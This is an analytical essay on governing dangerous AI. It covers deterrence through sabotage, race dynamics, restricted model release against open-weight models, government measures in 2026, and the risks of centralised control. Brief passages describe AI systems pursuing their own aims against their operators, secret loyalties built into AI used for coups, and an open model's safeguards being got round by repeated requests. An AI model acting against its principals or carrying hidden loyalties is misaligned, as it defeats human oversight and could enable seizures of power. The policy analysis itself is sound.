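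AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states could observe rival AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are visible, but better methods are harder to see and can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had taken far less computing power than its American competitors. Progress might also come faster than spies can report it, and they would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced models. A state may spread false information to look further behind than it is. Spies who can watch a project closely can also steal its ideas, which would speed up the race.

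Either a missed bid for dominance or a false alarm could be disastrous. If one of 100 projects is a real bid, spies who catch 90 per cent of real bids and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless projects will raise about six alarms on average, five of them false. If they were more cautious and flagged only 0.5 per cent of harmless projects, but caught only half of real bids as a result, about half of their alarms would still be false and they would have an even chance of missing the real bid.

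Rivals must also be able to reach the project and do lasting damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could deny a state progress. If each attack set a project back by three months, the attacker would have to succeed four times a year just to keep it where it was. The engineers would still know what they had learned and would probably keep copies of their work elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Such a threat is also hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons.

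The third condition is agreement about what would trigger an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns especially of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and quickly build better systems. But this could begin gradually. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If the start of recursive self-improvement had been the agreed trigger, it would be hard to say on which day it occurred.

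Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that victims may be unable to identify the saboteur or retaliate. He also asks whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn these threats into a stable deterrent.

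That is a good reason to want the measures, such as better communication and agreed ways to check what the other side is doing, but a weaker reason to expect deterrence to hold. AI Frontiers describes how two governments might both attack because each expected the other to attack first. A technology that was only supposed to be decisive over rivals would then create the same fear as one that is decisive if used first. States might well sabotage each other's projects occasionally, as they already do with nuclear programmes, but given the objections, the threat of sabotage alone is unlikely to prevent a superintelligence for decades.

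### Whether racing is rational

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear first strike with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do whatever people can do intellectually. In its nuclear model, a first strike is just worthwhile if the prize for succeeding is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails to do so, and I is the cost of the strike itself. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, and 9,100 if the chance is 10 per cent. A secure second-strike capability makes π very small, so almost no prize would justify an attack.

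The model of the AGI race assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser gets practically nothing. If the winner fails to make its system pursue the intended aims, the loser suffers the disaster too. Staying out of the race therefore does not protect a state from either danger.

But this makes racing look rational only if the rival will race anyway. Let winning be worth 100, losing −100, and a lasting joint pause 0. Suppose a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by more than 1,000. If its rival is willing to pause, a state then does better by joining the pause than by racing alone. But if the rival races regardless, pausing lets it win and leaves much of the danger in place.

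As with Schelling's householder and burglar, the problem is fear of the other side. For this reason, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the AI race a "trust dilemma" in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. The paper models two states that can race or pause, and looks for the costs at which pausing serves their own interests. It also distinguishes a leader, which may be able to pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

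Which dilemma states face depends on how likely and how bad they think a disaster would be. If the chance of disaster in the example were 1 per cent instead of 10, a state would prefer the pause only if the loss from a disaster exceeded 10,000. Two governments that disagree about the risk may therefore face different dilemmas, and the less worried one will see little reason to pause.

### One project or several

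Another way to end a race between AI developers is to centralise development in a single project. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would, and should, take charge of building superintelligence. He thought private companies could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that the United States needed a comfortable lead so that it could slow down for safety at a critical moment. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

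Competition at home can keep a country from using its full lead over a foreign rival to pause AI development. If three American companies are a month apart and the nearest foreign competitor is six months behind the leader, the leading company can pause for only a month before another American company catches up. A merged project could pause for six months before the foreign competitor caught up. It could also pool the companies' chips, and the government would have only one set of secrets to protect.

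Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and opposed centralising. They thought one big government project might make China race harder and spend more on stealing its work, which might shrink its lead over China even if it was better protected than any company. Their main worry was that a single project would remove the check that competing companies place on each other's power. *Superintelligence Strategy* also opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI, because rivals would notice it and might attack it or speed up their own work.

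An international project would avoid some of these problems. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would centralise control of one technology, much like the international ownership of atomic plants that the United States proposed in 1946. It would face the same inspection problem, since states would have to open their data centres to foreigners before they could be sure that nobody was cheating.

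The case for either a national or an international project depends on the capability being decisive over rivals, because otherwise there is much less to gain from merging the companies. But a national project with a decisive capability would create the lone holder that other countries fear, and its leaders might use the system against their own citizens. The case for a single project is strongest if there is good evidence that a decisive system is near and that a few extra months of safety work would make a big difference. The case for an international project also requires a way to check for secret projects, which does not yet exist.

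### Restriction or resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that AI is likely to be decisive in any of these senses. They expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do.

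They therefore prefer resilience to "nonproliferation", their term for restricting who can have powerful AI. They argue that restrictions will fail because many people know how to build these models and the cost of matching any given level of performance keeps falling, so governments would need extraordinary international cooperation to enforce the limits. They also argue that relying on restrictions makes the world fragile. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models away from bad actors, one leak can undo it. Restrictions also reduce competition, so more people depend on the same few models and share the same weaknesses.

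An AI model often can't determine the purpose of a request. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may want it for marketing or for phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences closer to the harm, in email filters, web browsers and better-maintained software. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and defenders can use AI to improve them.

This is convincing for fraud and much of cybersecurity, where people can survive a successful attack and repair the damage, but less so for a contagious pathogen. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that biology favours the attacker. Most of the lamps, respirators and detectors that could change this are not yet in place.

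Amodei worries mainly that AI could give untrained people abilities that now require training. A disturbed person who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill, while a trained virologist usually has a career and little wish to kill. A model that guided a beginner through each step could give the disturbed person the virologist's abilities. Suppose 10,000 specialists each have a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, for a combined annual risk of 0.1 per cent. If a model gives the same ability to 10,000 other people whose chance is one in a million each, the number of capable people doubles but the risk rises elevenfold, to 1.1 per cent.

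In this case AI would give anyone a decisive biological capability, though the only randomised laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gave little evidence that they could do this for beginners. Amodei wants companies to block dangerous answers, and he says the software Anthropic uses to do this accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. He also supports regulation, because a competitor can save that money by leaving the software out.

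Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, took a position between these two in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that limits on access will eventually fail or require very intrusive enforcement. But there is normally a delay between when the first company reaches a capability and when everyone else gets it. She calls this an "adaptation buffer" and thinks society should use it to prepare. She considers restriction and resilience complementary, and thinks the important question is how long the buffer lasts.

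### How long restricted release protects

Two companies tried restricted release in 2026. In June Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. In September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. The 2025 edition of those rules describes a model at this level as able, for example, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

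These safeguards work only while the company controls the model. Anybody can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how soon such models catch up. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

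The open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For $1,000, an attacker could run about 3,600 such tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 80 with Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards were only a minor obstacle, since the model refused only occasionally and usually complied after a few more attempts.

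A lag of four to seven months would put Astra's abilities in freely available models between January and April 2027. This estimate may be too early because progress is uneven. AISI warned that its result did not predict when open models would match the big jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026. A later British and American test supports this caution. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But access could spread sooner if somebody stole the weights or found a reliable way round the safeguards.

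Defenders must get access to the restricted model, use it to find flaws, write the fixes, and get people to install them before the lag runs out. For the table, we assume that the first three steps take two months, and that half of the remaining vulnerable computers then receive the fix every two months.

| Lag | Time left to install fixes | Computers still vulnerable at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
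| 4 months | 2 months | 50% |
| 7 months | 5 months | 18% |
| 10 months | 8 months | 6% |

Giving trusted defenders the model two months before its release would cut the figure for a four-month lag from 50 to 25 per cent. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. Some old machines in hospitals and factories never get updates, and their owners would have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

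AISI says its results apply only to cybersecurity. A similar lag in biology would leave time to prepare a vaccine within 100 days, provided that someone knew which disease to expect, but not to refit the world's buildings with germicidal lights. Restricted release can therefore protect people against problems they can fix in months, but where defences take longer, it has to be combined with controls on something physical, such as DNA synthesis.

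Slowing down the leading companies would give defenders more time before the next dangerous capability existed. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two matter more for the lag between the leading companies and the makers of open-weight models. If American companies paused for six months while the makers of open-weight models carried on, the most advanced systems would still be delayed, but the leaders could lose their advantage and defenders their head start.

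### Where the nuclear and biological comparisons fail

Copying an AI model takes only storage space, whereas building another nuclear bomb takes more fissile material. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything. In this respect AI is more like a pathogen, which can be grown from a single sample. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, though, and few companies can make the best ones. Restricting chips can therefore limit the training and large-scale use of the most advanced models, but it does much less to stop someone who only needs to run a small model a few times.

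AI capability is also continuous. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, was a distinct event that other governments could detect. No comparable event marks when a model becomes capable enough to endanger a country, and at present the companies developing the models decide where to set the threshold. This makes it harder to write a treaty or defend a red line. Nuclear capability was partly a matter of degree too, since the United States had atomic bombs in 1946 but too few to defeat the Soviet Union.

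The biggest difference is that an AI system might act against the wishes of the people who run it. A system pursuing its own aims might have no cities to lose, so threats of retaliation might not deter it. Central control would not remove this danger, because deciding who may use a system does little good if the system does not obey them. It could still help if the authority was more careful than competing companies, or if it stopped anyone from building such a system until researchers knew how to control it.

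### What governments had done by December 2026

The American government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to stop the models from accessing computer systems they were not meant to use.

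CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by then.

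A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report early in 2027. It may consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get past their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Some Democrats in Congress object that a task force cannot replace enforceable rules. The accord could make the companies more careful, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

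In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

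Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

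The incident channel could help with one problem with MAIM, because a government that can ask about a suspicious event has less reason to assume the worst. But the two countries are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures.

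The chip rules are the easiest of these measures to enforce, and they might lengthen the lag by making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. They fall far short of central control because they restrict only one input to AI and serve only one country. Neither government has announced a limit on how capable a model its own companies may build, or a right for the other to inspect their data centres.

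## Dangers of central control and proposals to divide it

No government or agency has the power to halt dangerous AI projects everywhere, or to inspect every laboratory. Suppose governments did create such an authority. To keep a decisive capability from everyone else, it would have to hold that capability itself or be able to get it quickly. It could then cause the kind of catastrophe it existed to prevent:

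- The ruler may abuse the authority's powers.
- A faction may capture an authority that used to behave well.
- Somebody on its staff may release what it guards, by accident or on purpose.
- The authority may collapse and leave its weapons and experts to whoever gets there first.

### Whether a worldwide tyranny could last

The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A world government that killed the same share of people would easily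 pass the threshold for a catastrophe.

Totalitarian regimes have usually been short-lived. *What the Future Holds* (Caplan, 2005) points out that Hitler's rule lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan attributes this to a dilemma over succession rather than luck. A totalitarian regime will last only if its next leaders still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime must let its rising officials learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what the officials see abroad demoralises them. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with.

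North Korea fits this argument quite well. The Kim family has kept power through two successions by cutting its people off from a much richer neighbour, and the country has stayed poor. A world government could isolate its officials from other ideas without falling behind anyone.

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In the same chapter he lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. These are guesses, but they show how much he relies on rival countries to prevent such a government. In a post on Econlib (2008) he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for a world government, which might be the greater threat. A reader replied that asteroid watchers wanted only tens of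 millions of dollars for telescopes and other equipment. Air filters and respirators do not need a world government either, so Caplan's warning has little force against them.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia at below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Such a regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. If each step had a one in five chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.8 per cent. *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a forum discussion, opens by doubting that any such system could survive for more than a hundred generations. A reply suggests that a world government might use genetic engineering to make people more docile. But even a tyranny that lasted only two centuries would refute the premise that central control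 would be safe.

Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure. He adds that it might become sluggish or drift from the public interest, because it would be even further from ordinary people than national governments are. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people could not escape its policies by moving abroad, so it would not need a wall like East Germany's to keep its citizens in.

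Bostrom replies that a surveillance system that well-meaning people build in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if it keeps frightened people from building a harsher one after an attack. This is possible, but its builders cannot choose who runs it fifty years later.

### Accidents and betrayal inside the controlling body

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

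In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

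The Soviet state strictly controlled who could work with anthrax, but spores still leaked from its own laboratory in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak. If the laboratory had leaked a contagious virus instead, the outbreak might have spread beyond the city.

The American anthrax letters of 2001 may be a case of betrayal. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI based its case partly on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask that Ivins looked after.

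There are serious doubts about this finding. Other people had access to spores from the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues did not believe he could have prepared the powder without anyone noticing. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove it. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who turned out to be innocent and received a $5.8 million settlement. But a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who reviewed Ivins's medical records thought the records supported the FBI's conclusion.

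If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert whom the government had vetted and licensed to work with anthrax. Screening DNA orders or restricting access to approved laboratories would not have stopped him.

Leaders may not know what their own organisations are doing. Koblentz argues that biological programmes are especially hard to oversee because governments keep them secret. In May 1990 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop its weapons work. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, got a loophole added to the decree so that funding would continue, then hid the decree from the directors of his institutes. In the United States, CIA scientists kept a small stock of toxins after President Nixon had ordered all such weapons destroyed, and Congress found out only in 1975.

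An authority that guarded the world against engineered diseases would face the same problem, and its governing council might know as little as Gorbachev did. The authority would have to keep some of its knowledge secret, and it might also do its own weapons research, as the consultants who designed the atomic authority proposed in 1946 wanted that body to do.

When such an organisation breaks down, its stocks and skills remain. South Africa ended its chemical and biological programme in 1993 but did not properly destroy or account for all its documents and materials, which were still a proliferation risk a decade later. The collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay, and Western governments funded civilian research partly to stop them from selling their skills. If a world authority had gathered all the dangerous work into its own laboratories,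 its collapse could be worse, especially if countries had stopped maintaining their own defences.

### One leader's authority over nuclear weapons

The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Officers check that the order really comes from the president, but they do not decide whether it is wise. They should refuse an illegal order, though they might have only minutes to judge whether it is one. This arrangement allows a fast response, since a missile from Russia could arrive within about half an hour.

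In 1974, as the Watergate scandal brought down President Nixon, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. This instruction might have prevented a disaster, but it was improvised and its legality was doubtful.

Giving the decision to more people creates a different danger. Ellsberg has written that for much of the Cold War, officers several ranks below the president had authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. This made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also increased the number of people who could start a war.

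The Soviet Union had three briefcases for authorising a nuclear attack. During the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters had all three at one point. The coup failed within three days, partly because soldiers refused to attack the Russian parliament.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Rulers and plotters have always needed other people to do much of the work. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay, and conspirators can inform the police. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing these people. They describe three dangers. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that obey only him. Somebody inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than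 anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Suppose a coup needs 50 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is only 8 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to 77 per cent, though the coup could still fail for other reasons.

*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to hacking. Once other developers catch up with Anthropic's Mythos, a small group could attack important computer systems faster and with less skill. Such a group might not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt the right systems at the right moment. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, and nobody has yet taken over a country this way.

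AI could also help a tyranny to last. According to 80,000 Hours, past totalitarian regimes fell because of foreign rivals, resistance at home or problems with succession. Better weapons could defeat the rivals, and better surveillance could defeat the resistance, though new technology could also help the resistance to organise. A dictator could avoid the need for a human successor by instructing an AI system to carry on his policies after his death. But nobody knows how to make an AI system pursue someone's aims reliably for centuries.

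Caplan's estimates look too low in light of these arguments, because he made them before anyone had AI systems like today's. His figure of 25 per cent over a thousand years, for a world with a single country, corresponds to about 0.03 per cent a year. If AI made the danger ten times as great, the chance would reach 25 per cent in a century. But no good evidence supports any particular multiple, and AI also makes a world of many states more dangerous. A faction that seized one leading country might use that country's AI to dominate the others, a step it would not need under central control.

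### Whether control would still reduce the total danger

Suppose that without central control, outsiders (everyone except the controlling body) create an annual hazard of 1 per cent, and that central control cuts this to 0.1 per cent but adds a hazard of its own. In the table, the hazards are assumed to be small, independent and constant.

| | Hazard from outsiders | Hazard from the controlling body | Total per year | Catastrophe within fifty years |
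| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No central control | 1% | None | 1% | 39% |
| Safer controlling body | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 26% |
| More dangerous controlling body | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | 42% |

On these numbers, control is worth having if the controlling body adds a hazard of less than 0.9 per cent a year. The answer depends just as much on how dangerous outsiders were to begin with. If their hazard was only 0.2 per cent and control cut it to 0.02 per cent, even the safer controlling body would raise the total to 0.52 per cent. The size of that initial hazard is a large part of the disagreement between Caplan and people who are more worried about technology. Of all the disasters in the book containing his chapter, only nuclear war gave Caplan pause.

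Control may also reduce the danger from outsiders by less than its supporters hope if oppression radicalises people, as Ćirković fears. If radicalisation raised the outsiders' hazard under control from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, the total hazard with the safer controlling body would be 1.1 per cent, and control would make things worse.

Adding up the hazards also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. People might recover from an epidemic in a few decades, but a tyranny could prevent recovery for centuries. Anyone who thinks a lasting tyranny would be ten times as bad as an epidemic should give the probability of tyranny ten times the weight.

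Even the safer controlling body does not satisfy the premise, because a 0.6 per cent annual risk of catastrophe compounds to 95 per cent over five centuries. The annual risk would have to keep falling to satisfy it, and dividing the controlling body is the most obvious way to make it safer.

### Mutual restraint without a world state

Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, agrees that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy, a world with no authority above states. He thinks we should expect either a catastrophic war or some kind of world government. But he doubts that a world state could form the way states usually have. States have grown by conquest, and nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy an enemy but hard to conquer one. States have also united against outsiders, and humanity has none unless people settle in space.

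He therefore distinguishes world government from a world state. In his proposal, states would accept increasingly binding restraints on each other, dismantle some weapons and make the rest slower to use. For example, they could store warheads away from missiles, so that preparing an attack would take days and other states could see it. There would be no central arsenal for anyone to abuse or capture. He regards existing arms control as an early form of this system.

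Mutual restraint suits weapons that are decisive if used first, because it removes the reason to hurry. A holdout could still defeat it, since a state that kept a few missiles ready while its rivals dismantled theirs would have the advantage that Brodie feared from secret bombs. Mutual restraint would also do little to stop a small group with a pathogen unless each state policed its own laboratories.

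Deudney is not confident that states will act in time. He used to think the shock of a nuclear attack would lead to major reforms, but he now fears it might lead to more arms racing and further attacks. His claim that nobody could conquer the world depends on the assumption that no state will again become vastly stronger than the rest, but a state with the only superintelligence might.

### Requiring several keys

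Another way to divide control is to require several people or institutions to agree. One measure in Deudney's earlier book *Bounding Power* (2007) is a global agency that would hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and release them only if certain conditions were met. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, before the United States used nuclear weapons first, the defence secretary would have to certify that the president's order was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only if several independent bodies give permission and that shows each official only the information they need.

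More keys make misuse harder, but they also make justified actions easier to block. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 2 per cent chance of supporting a misuse and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a justified request.

| Consent required | Chance that a misuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified action is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One keyholder | 2% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 10% |
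| Any two of three | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.1% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree is better on both counts than relying on one person, but only if the keyholders are independent. A president can dismiss a defence secretary who refuses, and the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup got control of all three nuclear briefcases. Keyholders from rival countries would be harder for one group to control, but also more likely to block each other for political reasons. For example, a state that suspects a permanent member of the UN Security Council of making biological weapons can ask the Council to investigate, but the suspect can veto the investigation.

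Deadlock does less harm when the keys control the use of a weapon than when they control an urgent response. Five governments that cannot agree to fire a missile will leave it unfired, but if they cannot agree to search a laboratory, an attacker may release the virus. Giving a global agency a share of the launch codes would prevent many unauthorised attacks, but a state might strike first if it expected the agency to delay its victim's retaliation. Betts and Waxman avoid this problem by leaving the president free to respond quickly to an attack.

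### Many centres of control

In polycentric governance, many independent bodies make overlapping decisions and take account of each other. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea in 1961 to describe American cities in which dozens of local governments provided public services. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later applied it to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries could cut emissions and learn from each other without waiting for a global treaty.

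This removes the single point of failure. If one regulator becomes corrupt, others carry on, and people can compare the results or move elsewhere. But the Ostroms' examples are mostly problems in which partial success is useful. A city that halves its emissions has helped, even if its neighbour does nothing. A decisive weapon is different because an attacker has to succeed only once.

Whether many centres can stop such an attacker depends on whether the attacker must pass every check or can choose which one to face. If someone trying to make a virus must get past a DNA supplier, a laboratory's safety committee and the police, and each independently stops 90 per cent of attackers, only one in a thousand succeeds. But if attackers can choose between ten countries, and nine stop 99 per cent of attackers while the tenth stops half, sensible attackers will go to the tenth and half of them will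 succeed.

The other nine countries could refuse to sell DNA, synthesis machines and advanced chips to the tenth, but this would work only if none of them sold to it anyway for the profit. If the holdout could make everything it needed, the other nine would have to accept the risk or use force.
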